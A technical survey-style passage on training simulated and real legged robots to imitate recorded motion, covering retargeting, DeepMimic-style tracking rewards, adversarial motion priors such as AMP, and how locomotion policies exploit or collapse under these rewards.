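One way to avoid reference motions that a robot cannot perform is to generate the references with a simulated robot. In *ReActor*, Müller and colleagues train a policy to follow human motion in a physics simulator, then use the robot's motion as the reference for a second policy. The user only marks which robot parts correspond to which human parts. During training, the program adjusts constant offsets for these parts and a vertical shift for each clip to reduce the difference between the targets and the robot's motion. Because the offsets do not vary over time, the program cannot reduce this difference by gradually flattening the movement.

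The simulator prevents body parts from passing through each other or through the floor. On the G1, feet that should have been planted slid at an average of 0.17 cm/s, compared with 1.25 cm/s for GMR and 2.00 cm/s for OmniRetarget, another optimization-based method. Policies trained on the resulting motions completed 97.5 percent of test episodes, compared with 89.9 percent for GMR and 95.5 percent for OmniRetarget. On Lima, a robot 84 cm tall, they completed 95.1 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for GMR and 79.9 percent for OmniRetarget.

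This comparison favours references that are easy to follow. Each method's second policy is scored against that method's own retargeted motion, so a method could score better by simplifying the human movement. The published metrics do not directly measure how closely the robot's poses match the person's. The references can also be physically impossible for the real robot, because the policy can apply an artificial force to the pelvis during retargeting. This force helps with movements such as handstands by a robot without hands. The reward penalizes it, but a heavier penalty makes more of the difficult motions fail.

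### When no feasible motion matches the reference

However careful the retargeting, some references contain poses that the body cannot reach, or accelerations that its motors cannot produce. The policy then still maximizes the same reward, but only over the set F of motions that the body can perform:

best motion = the motion in F with the highest Σ γᵗ r(body at t, reference at t)

If the reference is in F, it is the best motion under an imitation reward alone. Otherwise, the policy settles on the feasible motion closest to the reference, with distance measured by the reward. The reward's weights on angles and positions then determine which motion is closest, and its foot contacts may differ from those of the reference.

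Take a recording of someone standing on a 5 cm step, in a simulator without the step. The robot can stand flat with every joint at the recorded angle, which leaves its whole body 5 cm too low. It can also stand on tiptoe. This brings its hands and trunk to the recorded height but bends both ankles by about 0.3 radian and leaves the middle of each foot 2.5 cm too low. The *DeepMimic* formula gives these imitation rewards:

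| Weights | Standing flat | On tiptoe |
|---|---|---|
| Original: pose 0.65, hands and feet 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Swapped: pose 0.15, hands and feet 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The robot stands on its soles with the original weights and on its toes with the swapped weights. Neither set of weights specifies contact with the ground, and the recording does not show which stance the designer would prefer.

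Müller and colleagues encounter the same problem when a recording shows a person climbing stairs that are missing from the simulator. They consider it unclear whether the robot should climb the missing stairs or perform the movement on the ground. ReActor does not strictly enforce the recorded contacts, so it produces a compromise before the second policy starts training. When the team retargeted human motion to a four-legged ANYmal, one policy stopped following the person's motion because doing so reduced the artificial force it used.

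Large errors can leave the policy with no useful compromise. In Lee's version of the BeyondMimic reward, a position error of 0.6 m across all tracked parts reduces the position term to exp(−4), or 0.018, so small improvements add almost no reward. The episode also ends if the torso's height differs too much from the reference. If the penetration in Araújo's dance recordings lowered the torso targets by more than this limit, no feasible motion could have succeeded, and this termination rule alone would explain the zero percent success rates.

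### How much freedom remains

For the motion in the reference clip, tracking suppresses degenerate gaits more strongly than the penalties in the earlier sections. An energy or smoothness penalty allows any low-energy or smooth movement, while a tracking reward specifies nearly the whole pose at every moment, so vibrating feet, a dragged leg or flailing arms directly reduce the reward. Tracking does not prevent exploits that leave the pose intact, and a policy can still exploit the tracking reward itself.

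However, the recording also fixes things the designer may want to vary. In *DeepMimic* the phase advances at a constant rate, which Peng and colleagues list as a limitation because the policy cannot easily adjust its timing after a push. The constant rate also restricts changes of speed. Their walking clip has a cycle of 1.26 seconds, so a character going from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s has to lengthen its stride from 1.26 to 1.89 metres to stay in time with the clip, whereas a person would also step faster. A clip of straight walking also contains no example of turning, so the policy loses imitation reward whenever it turns.

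Peng and colleagues relaxed this by using several clips at once and rewarding the policy for its best match:

r_imitation = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)

Given five clips of walking and turning, the character mostly matched the forward walk while its target direction stayed constant, and switched to the turning clips when the direction changed. The method suits clips of similar movements, but if the movements are very different, such as a frontflip and a sideflip, the policy may learn only some of them.

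The reference can also specify less of the body. Lee and colleagues first trained a policy to track complete poses, then used it to teach a second policy that receives only the desired position and orientation of the pelvis. A user can draw a path for the pelvis, and the policy determines how the arms and legs move. On the G1, the second policy followed 84.5 percent of the test paths when trained on their motion collection and 60.5 percent when trained on AMASS.

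Liao and colleagues removed the need for a reference at run time. They recorded their tracking policies performing many walking motions and trained a diffusion model on the results. Such a model starts from random noise and refines it in small steps, here into a short plan of future body states and actions. At each step, the program also nudges the plan toward a lower cost. For steering with a joystick, the cost is

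G = ½ Σ ‖planned velocity − joystick velocity‖²

Changing the cost gives the robot a new task, such as steering, reaching waypoints or avoiding obstacles, without retraining. In 50 joystick trials, the robot stayed upright and followed its commands 80 percent of the time when the model represented the body by the positions of its parts. When the model used joint angles instead, every trial failed, probably because small angle errors add up along each limb. The robot can also get stuck in its current movement if the task requires a very different one, because the model has few examples of transitions between the two.

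## Adversarial motion priors

A tracking reward compares the body with one recorded pose at a time, so the designer has to choose a clip and keep the policy synchronized with it. An adversarial motion prior instead trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish recorded movement from the policy's movement, and uses its score as the style reward. The policy can use any part of any clip at any moment, so a designer can combine a large, unsorted collection of recordings with a separate task.

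### From imitating actions to imitating movement

The method descends from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Their demonstrations contained both the states s and the actions a of an expert. The discriminator's output D lies between 0 and 1, and its training minimizes

−E_data[log D(s, a)] − E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where E_data averages over the demonstrations and E_policy over the policy's own experience. This pushes D toward 1 for demonstrations and toward 0 for the policy. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D(s, a)), which rises as its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the expert's. The two networks train in alternation. Nobody has to write a formula for similarity, whereas *DeepMimic* needed hand-set weights for angles, velocities and positions.

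Motion capture data contains no actions, but in 2017 Merel and colleagues showed that the discriminator can work without them. Their planar walker imitated a trained walker just as well when the discriminator received only states. This makes sense for a body with a motor at every joint, because two successive states largely determine the action between them. Imitation also worked between different bodies. A three-link arm learned to imitate a two-link arm when the discriminator received only the vector from the hand to the target, which both arms have.

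How well the researchers' humanoid imitated walking depended heavily on the discriminator's inputs. They had less than 30 seconds of recorded walking, which was noisy and physically inconsistent for the simulated body. When the discriminator received all the joint angles, the arms and, to a lesser extent, the legs moved jerkily. The walking improved dramatically, though they judged this by eye, when the discriminator received only the body's velocity and rotation rate and the positions of the hands, feet and head relative to the pelvis. Some single clips of about ten seconds were enough to teach a drunken or chicken-like walk, but others failed.

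### The AMP algorithm

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) brought motion quality close to that of motion tracking and combined the style reward with a task reward in a single training run. Its discriminator scores transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states a thirtieth of a second apart. Its input describes each state by the pelvis's linear and angular velocity, the rotation and velocity of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet, all relative to the body. These features don't include the goal, so the same recordings can be used for many tasks.

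GAIL's logarithmic loss gives the policy little guidance once the discriminator becomes confident, because its output flattens out. AMP replaces it with a least-squares loss:

E_data[(D − 1)²] + E_policy[(D + 1)²]

The discriminator now aims for 1 on recorded transitions and −1 on the policy's. Suppose a transition has probability p in the recordings and q under the policy. The output that minimizes p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)² is

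D = (p − q) / (p + q)

With this ideal discriminator, the loss becomes

2 − Σ (p − q)² / (p + q)

The sum is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Peng and colleagues, citing a proof by Mao and colleagues (2017), describe the method as minimizing the Pearson chi-squared divergence between the recordings and the policy. This divergence squares the difference between two distributions and divides the result by one of them. More exactly, the sum is twice the divergence of the policy's distribution from the average of the policy's and the recordings' distributions.

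The policy does not receive this sum as its reward. At each step it receives

r_style = max[0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²]

which is 1 for D = 1, 0.75 for D = 0 and 0 for D = −1. A policy that matched the recordings perfectly would have D = 0 everywhere and earn 0.75. That is also the highest average it can earn against an ideal discriminator, so this reward favours matching the recordings too.

Suppose the recordings contain only one kind of step, and the policy spends half its time taking that step and half vibrating its feet. The ideal D is 0.33 for the steps and −1 for the vibration, which gives rewards of 0.89 and 0 and an average of 0.44. If the policy stops vibrating, D for the steps falls to 0, but the average reward rises to 0.75.

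Two additions stabilize training. A gradient penalty adds

(w/2) E_data[‖∇D‖²], with w = 10

to the discriminator's loss, where the gradient is taken with respect to the features. If D sloped at the recorded transitions, the policy would keep getting a reason to move past them, and the two networks could chase each other in circles. Without this penalty, performance fluctuated widely during training and the final movement had visible flaws. It mattered more than any other component the researchers removed. The second addition is a replay buffer, a store of transitions from earlier rounds, which keeps the discriminator from fitting only the policy's latest habits.

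In each round of training, the program runs the policy, scores every transition with the discriminator and adds the style reward to the task reward:

r = w_task r_task + w_style r_style

The training algorithm saves the policy's transitions in a buffer, updates the discriminator on equal numbers of recorded and stored transitions, and then updates the policy with PPO. Episodes start from random recorded poses and usually end when the character falls, as in *DeepMimic*.

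### The rate of exchange between style and task

Peng and colleagues weighted the style and task rewards equally, at 0.5 each. Escontrela and colleagues used 0.65 for style and 0.35 for the task, giving style 1.86 times the weight of the task.

With equal weights on the task and style rewards, a policy that drops from D = 0 to D = −1 loses 0.375 of reward per step. If the task reward runs from 0 to 1, abandoning the recorded style in this way increases the total reward only when it raises the task reward by more than 0.75. A policy that performs the task perfectly at D = −1 therefore earns the same total as one that stays at D = 0 and earns a quarter of the task reward.

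How much a small improvement adds to the style reward also depends on how natural the movement already is. Raising D by 0.1 adds about 0.10 when D starts at −1, but only about 0.05 when it starts at 0. Below −1 the reward is zero, so small improvements don't increase it.

### Imitating single clips

Peng and colleagues measured how closely the method can imitate by training policies on one clip at a time, with no task reward, and comparing them with *DeepMimic*-style tracking. The error is the average distance between simulated and recorded joint positions, relative to the pelvis and after time warping. Each reported error is an average over three trained policies.

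| Clip | Tracking | AMP |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.8 cm | 3.0 cm |
| Run | 2.8 cm | 7.5 cm |
| Crawl | 4.4 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Backflip | 7.6 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Sideflip | 19.1 cm | 12.4 cm |
| Front flip | 27.8 cm | 42.5 cm |
| Dog trot | 1.9 cm | 2.6 cm |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 clips and usually learned faster. This is expected because the tracking policy is given the next pose, while AMP's policy gets only a score for the last thirtieth of a second. Most of AMP's errors are still small for a whole body, except on the front flip, where the character learned to shuffle forward instead of flipping.

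AMP's advantage is that it can combine different movements. In one task, the character had to reach a target and hit it. The recordings showed people walking or punching, never one after the other, but the policy learned to walk up to the target and then punch. When the researchers added clips of people getting up, a character that fell forward learned to roll as it got up, which no clip showed. On the tasks where the researchers also trained policies without motion data, AMP's task performance was comparable and its movement was far more lifelike.

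### The cost of a narrow dataset

Comparable performance depends on recordings that suit the task. In the Target Heading task, a humanoid must travel in a given direction at a given speed, and the maximum return is 1.

| Recordings | Length | Clips | Commanded speed | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 434 s | 56 | 1–5 m/s | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 s | 9 | 1–5 m/s | 0.46 |
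| Running only | 204 s | 47 | 1–5 m/s | 0.63 |
| Stealthy walk | 137 s | 3 | 1 m/s | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 18 s | 1 | 1 m/s | 0.94 |

When trained on the mixed recordings, the character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at 2.5 m/s and ran at 4.5 m/s, although the reward did not specify a gait. It walked at every commanded speed when trained only on walking clips, and so failed to reach the fast ones, while training only on running clips left it unable to move slowly enough.

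The mixed collection seems to be the two narrow ones put together, since their lengths, clips and performers add up to its totals. This makes it twice as large, but size is unlikely to be the reason for the higher return. The zombie policy reached a return of 0.94 with 18 seconds of recorded motion from one person, because its task only required moving at 1 m/s. The return depends on whether the recordings cover the movements that the task needs.

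The weights explain much of this. The discriminator's reference data contain only walking, so a policy that runs loses most of its style reward. By the arithmetic above, walking earns more total reward than running as long as it earns at least a quarter of the task reward. At the highest speeds it probably earns less than that, so running should have earned more in total. The policies still did not run, perhaps because training never got past the awkward gaits between walking and running.

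An unsuitable style also lowers the return on tasks that don't command a speed. When the humanoid had to dribble a football to a target, its return was 0.78 with the mixed recordings and 0.60 with the zombie walk. With a broad collection of clips, however, a policy may imitate only a few of them.

### A robot dog and 4.5 seconds of motion

Escontrela and colleagues applied the method to a real robot, the Unitree A1. They retargeted 4.5 seconds of data from a German shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot to the robot. Training used 4 billion simulated steps, about 4.2 years of experience, and took 16 hours on one graphics card. They compared the prior with the 13 hand-written style terms and with the task reward alone.

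| Commanded speed | Prior | Hand-written terms | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured speed (m/s)** | | | |
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | |
| 0.4 m/s | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

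With the task reward alone, the robot moved by vibrating its legs at high speed and with large torques, so its feet hit the ground hard and in rapid succession. For a 12 kg robot, its cost of transport at the lowest speed corresponds to about 690 W of positive mechanical power, compared with 45 W for the policy trained with the prior. At the highest speed, the vibrating robot used about 980 W. Most of that power evidently went into the vibration at any speed, which is why the gait's cost of transport was highest at low speed.

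The researchers attributed the gait to inaccurate simulator dynamics and considered it too violent to try on the robot. They did not test it in a second simulator, so it is unknown how much of its speed came from simulation error. Vibration can move real objects, as toys with slanted bristles show, so the gait may be partly physically possible but beyond what real motors could sustain.

The prior removed the vibration without any of the 13 hand-written terms, but it made speed tracking slightly less accurate, with the robot always 3 to 9 cm/s too slow. This error may persist because a small increase in D offsets the lost speed reward. If the speed term has a weight of 1, falling short by 8 cm/s lowers the total reward by 0.027, and raising D from 0 to about 0.09 restores that amount.

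The robot also followed commanded speeds that were not in the dog recordings. The real A1 paced at 1 m/s, changed to a canter when the command jumped to 2 m/s, and steered through a course with sharp turns.

### Does the saving come from the dog?

Escontrela and colleagues attribute the low cost of transport to evolution, which has made dogs efficient, and to the policy's ability to change gait with speed. Their own comparison suggests that most of the saving comes from stopping the vibration, and that almost any method that does so would achieve it. The hand-written terms contain no recordings, yet they achieved 92 to 96 percent of the reduction in cost of transport from the vibrating gait to the prior's gait.

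The prior still used 21 to 32 percent less energy per metre than the hand-written reward, and vibration does not explain that difference. The dog data may explain it, but so may the weakness of the hand-written reward, which penalizes torque very lightly and power not at all. Fu and colleagues trained the same kind of robot with an energy penalty and no animal data, and reported 41 joules per metre at 0.9 m/s. The prior's figure works out to about 109 joules per metre at 0.8 m/s. The two studies used different simulations and may have counted braking differently, so the gap is only weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think that dog data save more energy than a well-chosen energy penalty.

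*Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) reports a lower cost of transport for a quadruped trained with animal-like motion priors than for one trained from scratch, without an energy term written for the purpose. It suggests that the baseline's reward did too little to restrain vertical motion and that the priors ruled out jumping gaits. It also notes that the priors have yet to be compared with explicit energy penalties.

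The best evidence that recordings contribute something more comes from Choi and colleagues, whose ordinary reward already penalized power, joint acceleration and abrupt commands. Adding human walking clips still saved 11.7 percent, but made speed tracking much worse. Given the existing penalties, reduced vibration is unlikely to explain that saving.

Even then, the policy copies the animal's movement but not how the animal powers it. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) argues that AMP captures visible patterns of motion but not passive dynamics, the movement that gravity, momentum and springy tissue produce without active effort. It adds a separate reward for softening impacts. A cleaner test of the dog's contribution would be to train a robot on recordings of a smooth but wasteful gait. If the cost of transport stayed low, the benefit would come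 from excluding bad movement rather than from the efficiency of dogs.

### Humanoids with and without the prior

Several recent studies have each trained a humanoid robot both with and without a prior. *DAMP* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this with the Noetix N2, a 1.2-metre humanoid that crosses rough ground without seeing it. During training, a robot moves to harder terrain when it covers more than half of the required distance and to easier terrain when it doesn't. The table gives the average terrain level reached.

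| Training | Stairs | Slopes | Scattered obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.76 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
| Without the motion prior | 4.74 | 4.89 | 4.32 |
| Without denoising | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.78 |
| Earlier method, with a motion prior | 4.54 | 4.65 | 4.33 |

Without the prior, the robot moved its left and right sides unevenly, and on difficult ground it lifted its legs too high and knocked its ankles together. Training also took longer and became more sensitive to the reward weights. On this robot, then, the prior improved task performance as well as appearance. It was not the most important component, though. Denoising trains the policy's network to reconstruct the true state of the body and the ground from noisy sensors, and removing it did more damage on every terrain. Shen and colleagues averaged repeated runs but give no spread. (As printed, their style reward is higher for movement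 that the discriminator attributes to the policy, which is presumably a misprint.)

*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger improvement in resistance to pushes. In its tests, sudden pushes from four directions changed the velocity of a simulated Unitree G1 by 3 m/s. The robot stayed up in 5.5 percent of trials when trained with task rewards alone and in 73.4 percent with AMP. The size of this gap calls for some caution, because the researchers tuned the added rewards on a similar push test, while the version without a prior had nothing to tune. The paper also gives conflicting figures for AMP. In its results on the largest push each method can withstand, AMP has more than 80 percent success at this same push strength.

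An optimizer computed the reference motions in this experiment for a simplified robot, a single rigid mass pushed by forces at the feet, and software then worked out matching joint poses. AMP's benefit therefore doesn't depend on human or animal data, at least for balance, and a well-organized example gait seems to be enough.

The same study replaced the poses in the discriminator's input with momentum, contact forces and foot contacts. Success rose to 91.4 percent, and the average recovery time fell from 4.8 to 2.5 seconds. A hand-written reward for matching the same quantities reached only 14.1 percent, so the learned comparison mattered as well as the choice of features. Shortening the discriminator's input from eight time steps to one reduced success from 91.4 to 28.1 percent. Lee and colleagues note that their method does nothing to make the joints move naturally, and that they did not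 compare it with AMP trained on good motion capture.

The humanoid studies also qualify the idea that a prior can replace a complex reward. On the A1, the prior replaced all 13 hand-written style terms. Shen and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each kept 14 reward terms alongside the prior, only two of which concern following commands. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) combines AMP with hand-written terms for motion quality, safety and the task on a humanoid named Cosmo, and reports that every group was critical in its ablations. Designers may have been less willing to rely on the discriminator for humanoids because a two-legged robot falls more easily than a four-legged one.

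Whether a prior helps may also depend on the gait. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, use AMP for walking, goose-stepping and climbing stairs, but not for running and jumping. They argue that a prior would turn a run into something like a fast walk, because the available recordings lack the large, explosive movements the robot needs. This fits the result for walking clips in the Target Heading task. However, their evidence compares goose-stepping with the prior to jumping without it, and their results table reports no gait under both conditions. The failure they predict could come from AMP itself or from a shortage of good running and jumping clips. The 2021 humanoid, which had 47 running clips, ran with the prior switched on.

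## How policies exploit tracking rewards and style discriminators

Tracking and style rewards measure how closely a policy's movement resembles recordings. Training raises this score, but a policy can score high with a movement that no animator would accept. Training can also converge on a wrong movement that scores low, which calls for a different remedy.

### Exploits, local optima and training failures

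An exploit earns at least as much reward as the intended movement. Better optimization will not remove it, so the designer has to change the reward. A policy stuck at a local optimum would earn more from the intended movement, but every small change to its current movement earns less. Better exploration or different starting states can help. In a training failure, the reward is too flat or too unstable to guide the policy. Comparing the policy's return with that of the intended movement shows whether the policy has found an exploit, but few papers report both returns.

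When *DeepMimic* trained policies without early termination, so that episodes continued after a fall, the character could lie on the ground and mime the recorded movement. Most of the reward compares joint angles and joint speeds, which can match the recording even if the body is not upright. By the published formula, a character that matched all of them while lying down would score at least 0.75 out of 1. In practice, the policies trained this way scored below 0.4 on the acrobatic skills, less than half as much as the full method, so miming was a local optimum. Peng and colleagues add that most of the early training data from such runs show a character struggling on the ground. The small backward hop that replaced the backflip in another test was closer to an exploit, because it scored only 0.06 less than the flip.

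The character in *AMP* that shuffled forward instead of doing a front flip was also at a local optimum, according to Peng and colleagues. It shuffled to avoid falling, which would have ended the episode. Suppose an attempted flip earns a style reward of 0.75 per step for 30 steps (one second) and then ends in a fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, its return is 19.5. A shuffle that earns 0.2 per step but lasts 20 seconds returns 20. A flip with a safe landing would return about 75, but the policy has to get through many failed flips to find it.

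A tracking method can remove the incentive to shuffle by ending the episode when the body strays too far from the recorded pose. AMP cannot do this because it has no set pose to compare the body with at each moment, which is also what lets it combine clips.

### Movement missing from the discriminator's input

Early termination after a fall does not suit rolling, which requires the body to touch the ground, so Peng and colleagues turned it off for such skills. When they also removed velocities from the discriminator's input, the character tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling. The discriminator could in principle have detected the missing motion from the two consecutive poses it received, but a joint turning at 2 radians per second moves only 0.067 radian between frames. When the joint stops, the velocity feature changes by 2, a difference 30 times as large and probably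 much easier for a network to learn. Restoring the velocities largely fixed the problem. Peng and colleagues evaluate these runs by pose error, not style reward, so it is unclear whether the held pose was an exploit or a local optimum.

The discriminator's inputs can also omit foot contact. *T-GMP* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a full-size humanoid to cross stairs, beams and gaps, using a discriminator that received joint angles, joint velocities, hand and foot positions relative to the pelvis, and a height map of the ground. The robot could still kick the edges of stairs on the way up and slide off them on the way down. A leg movement can look good and still end with half the sole over an edge, and none of these inputs directly measures how well the foot is supported. To fix this, *T-GMP* added a hand-written penalty based on the distance from the toe and sole to the ground. Removing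 the penalty lowered success on descending stairs from 93.8 to 85.9 percent, but lowered it by less than 3 points on every other terrain.

Poses also contain little information about the forces behind them. *ADP* replaced the pose features with momentum, contact forces and foot contacts, which made a simulated humanoid much better at recovering from pushes. The new features respond sooner. After a sideways push, their deviation from the reference data reached half of its full rise in 20 milliseconds, compared with 160 milliseconds for joint angles and speeds. With all the features, the humanoid survived 91.4 percent of pushes. This rate fell to 30.5 percent without foot contacts, 45.3 percent without momentum and 82.0 percent without contact forces.

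However, the comparison with AMP does not isolate the effect of these features. ADP's discriminator also received the commanded velocity and the robot's error in following it, whereas the AMP version received only joint-level features. Part of the improvement may come from giving the discriminator information about the commanded motion.

### Short windows

A discriminator that receives only two frames cannot check the order of a longer sequence. Suppose a boxer in a recording alternates left and right punches and returns to the same guard after each one. A policy that throws two lefts and then two rights produces every two-frame transition in the right proportion. Even an ideal discriminator would give it full reward, so this would be an exploit if the order mattered. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (Vollenweider, Bjelonic et al., 2022)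 describes a cruder risk, in which the policy oscillates between two states. The paper's remedy is a task reward that requires the whole movement.

Discriminators typically receive two to eight frames, according to a survey by Li, Hutter and Krause (2025), *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations*. Longer windows show the discriminator more of a motion's structure, but can lead it to penalize harmless differences in timing. In the ADP experiments, the success rate was 28.1 percent with one time step, 49.2 percent with four, 91.4 percent with eight and 33.6 percent with sixteen. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop at sixteen partly to the reference motions, which came from a simplified robot model whose timing the full robot could not match over a long window. They kept the reward weights fixed across these tests, which may have favoured the window length they had tuned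 for.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a policy reproduces only a few of the behaviours in its data. Peng and colleagues identify it as a weakness of AMP, because the ignored behaviours may be better for the task. Vollenweider and colleagues add that when several recorded styles suit the same task, the policy may choose the easiest or blend them.

AMP's reward does discourage collapse, but only mildly. Suppose a policy reproduces a share f of the recorded movement, in the right proportions, and never performs the rest. With an ideal discriminator, the formulas for AMP give an average style reward of

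r = 1 − 1/(1 + f)²

The style reward is 0.75 for a policy that reproduces all the recorded movement, 0.56 for one that reproduces half and 0.17 for one that reproduces a tenth. If style and task have equal weights, dropping half the recorded movement increases the total reward whenever it raises the task reward by more than 0.19.

Mode collapse can persist even when another gait would earn more reward. If the recordings contain walking and running but the policy only walks, the ideal discriminator gives running transitions the highest score, 1. The policy can only collect that reward by running, and the awkward movements between a walk and a run score close to 0, so walking is a local optimum.

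Uneven data have a similar effect even when training works correctly. In *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control*, Mo, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated the walking clips in AMP's collection 2, 5, 20 and 100 times, but not the other clips. The return on a target-reaching task fell from 408 to 395, 382, 361 and 361. The discriminator correctly rewarded resemblance to a collection that was now mostly walking clips.

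### Discriminators conditioned on style, speed, posture or terrain

The usual fix for mode collapse is to compare the policy only with recordings that suit the situation. Vollenweider and colleagues gave each style its own discriminator and recordings, and added the chosen style to the policy's input. A policy told to duck then earns less style reward for walking normally than for ducking. Their policy for a four-legged robot with wheels learned to walk, duck and stand on its hind legs about as well as policies trained on one skill each, but took longer to learn.

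*Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the style reward depend on posture and commanded speed. One discriminator covers getting up after a fall, and another covers walking and running. The second also receives the commanded speed v̂, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its reference samples come from a running clip with probability v̂ and from a walking clip otherwise. A walk therefore earns little style reward when the command calls for a sprint. At v̂ = 0.5, however, the reference is an equal mixture of walking and running samples, not examples of jogging.

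The program switches between the two discriminators when the body tilts past a fixed threshold. The paper gives this threshold as about 37 degrees, but its formula yields about 66. A single policy trained on only three clips enabled a real Unitree G1 to get up, walk and run. Lu and colleagues report no success rates and did not train a version with a single discriminator, so the demonstration does not show how much the switching helped.

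Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, tested fixed switching against gradual blending, also on a G1 that had to get up and then walk. Their three discriminators receive 1, 5 and 10 frames, which suit single postures, short movements and the rhythm of walking. A number α rises from 0 to 1 as the robot recovers, and the style rewards are blended in the proportions

(1 − α)² : 4α(1 − α) : α²

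The switched version uses only the discriminator with the largest share, so it switches abruptly between discriminators at α = 0.2 and α = 0.8. The table gives the percentage of simulated trials in which the robot got up, followed its command and did not fall again, averaged over three kinds of starting position.

| Discriminators | Flat | Gravel | 10° slope | 15° slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, blended | 98.0 | 97.1 | 93.3 | 89.2 |
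| Three, switched | 96.6 | 91.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| One | 95.4 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 73.9 |

Three discriminators with abrupt switching were only 1 to 2 points better than one, so most of the benefit came from blending. Under the policy trained with switching, the real robot repeatedly went back to getting-up movements when it was already upright, and eventually fell. The discriminators do not run on the robot, so the policy must have learned this behaviour from the sudden changes in reward. The choice of starting positions mattered even more than the discriminators. When Xu and colleagues sampled fallen poses and terrains uniformly, instead of favouring difficult combinations, success on the steepest slope fell to 65.2 percent.

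In T-GMP, the discriminator's height map has the same purpose as the commanded speed in Lu's method. Success rates in percent show that it helped on some terrains but not on others:

| Training | Beam | Stairs up | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.9 | 96.5 | 93.8 |
| No height map in the discriminator | 81.4 | 96.1 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary AMP | 86.7 | 89.1 | 82.6 |

Crossing a beam requires outstretched arms, which a discriminator without the map would compare with arm movements from every other terrain. Guo and colleagues also measured how clearly the robot's movements on different terrains formed separate groups. The score rose from 0.095 with AMP to 0.127 with the full method. A version that drew recorded transitions at random, instead of generating them to suit the terrain, scored highest at 0.168. Guo and colleagues attribute that score to disordered movement, so clearer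 separation between terrains does not prove that the robot moves well.

Mo and colleagues' program learns which recorded motions suit the current goal without using labels or thresholds. It infers this from actions that turned out better than expected, then gives those motions more weight when training a small addition to the discriminator. In the test with repeated walking clips, the return fell by at most 2.8 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for AMP. The method only reweights recorded motions, so it cannot supply a movement missing from the collection.

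Another group of methods gives the policy a latent code, a short list of numbers that selects a behaviour, and trains it so that different codes produce different movements. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) uses codes on a sphere to preserve the variety of a large collection of combat motions. If a second policy chooses codes purely to earn task reward, it may exploit them by choosing ones that never occurred in the original training and that produce unnatural movement. Peng and colleagues describe this weakness in the latent-code models they compared with AMP.

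### Saturation and overshooting

Early in training, the policy moves so poorly that the discriminator can recognize its movement with near certainty. The discriminator then saturates and gives almost the same score to every movement the policy tries. With the original GAIL reward, −log(1 − D), raising D tenfold from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds only 0.0009 to the reward, so the policy gets no useful signal from the improvement. Li and colleagues consider this training failure especially troublesome on rough terrain, where useful experience is already rare.

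AMP's least-squares loss reduces the problem, but its reward is still flat at zero for any D below −1. Vollenweider and colleagues kept the loss and changed the reward to

r = log(1 + e^D)

Raising D from −2 to −1 now adds 0.19 to the reward. However, the new reward also gives 0.31 per step to a movement with D = −1, which the discriminator attributes to the policy, so the policy can collect more reward just by prolonging an episode. The new reward also keeps rising above D = 1, the target value for recorded movement, and reaches 3.05 at D = 3, whereas AMP's own reward peaks at D = 1 and falls to zero at D = 3.

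A discriminator can give higher scores to movements just beyond the recordings than to the recordings themselves. For example, if it has learned that recorded knees bend further than the policy's, it may score an exaggerated bend higher still. AMP's gradient penalty discourages this, but it applies only at the recorded transitions. A movement far from the recordings can therefore still score highly until the policy produces it and the discriminator learns to reject it.

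Wasserstein losses are another answer to saturation. Instead of classifying movements, the network maximizes the gap between its average scores,

E_data[D] − E_policy[D]

while a constraint limits how steeply D can change. Suppose one movement differs from the recordings by 1 radian at a single joint and another by 0.5 radian. A saturated classifier gives both a score near the minimum. If the steepest permitted slope is 1 per radian, a Wasserstein network can score the closer movement 0.5 higher, however easily it can tell both from the recordings. Li and colleagues cite WASABI and HumanMimic as robot controllers trained this way. The scores have no natural upper or lower limit, which makes it harder to choose a weight for them against the task reward.

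### Differential discriminators

A discriminator can also replace the hand-set weights in a tracking reward. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) give the discriminator the difference between the character's state and the recorded state at the same moment. Perfect tracking makes every entry zero, so the discriminator needs only one positive example, a vector of zeros. All the differences the policy produces are negative examples.

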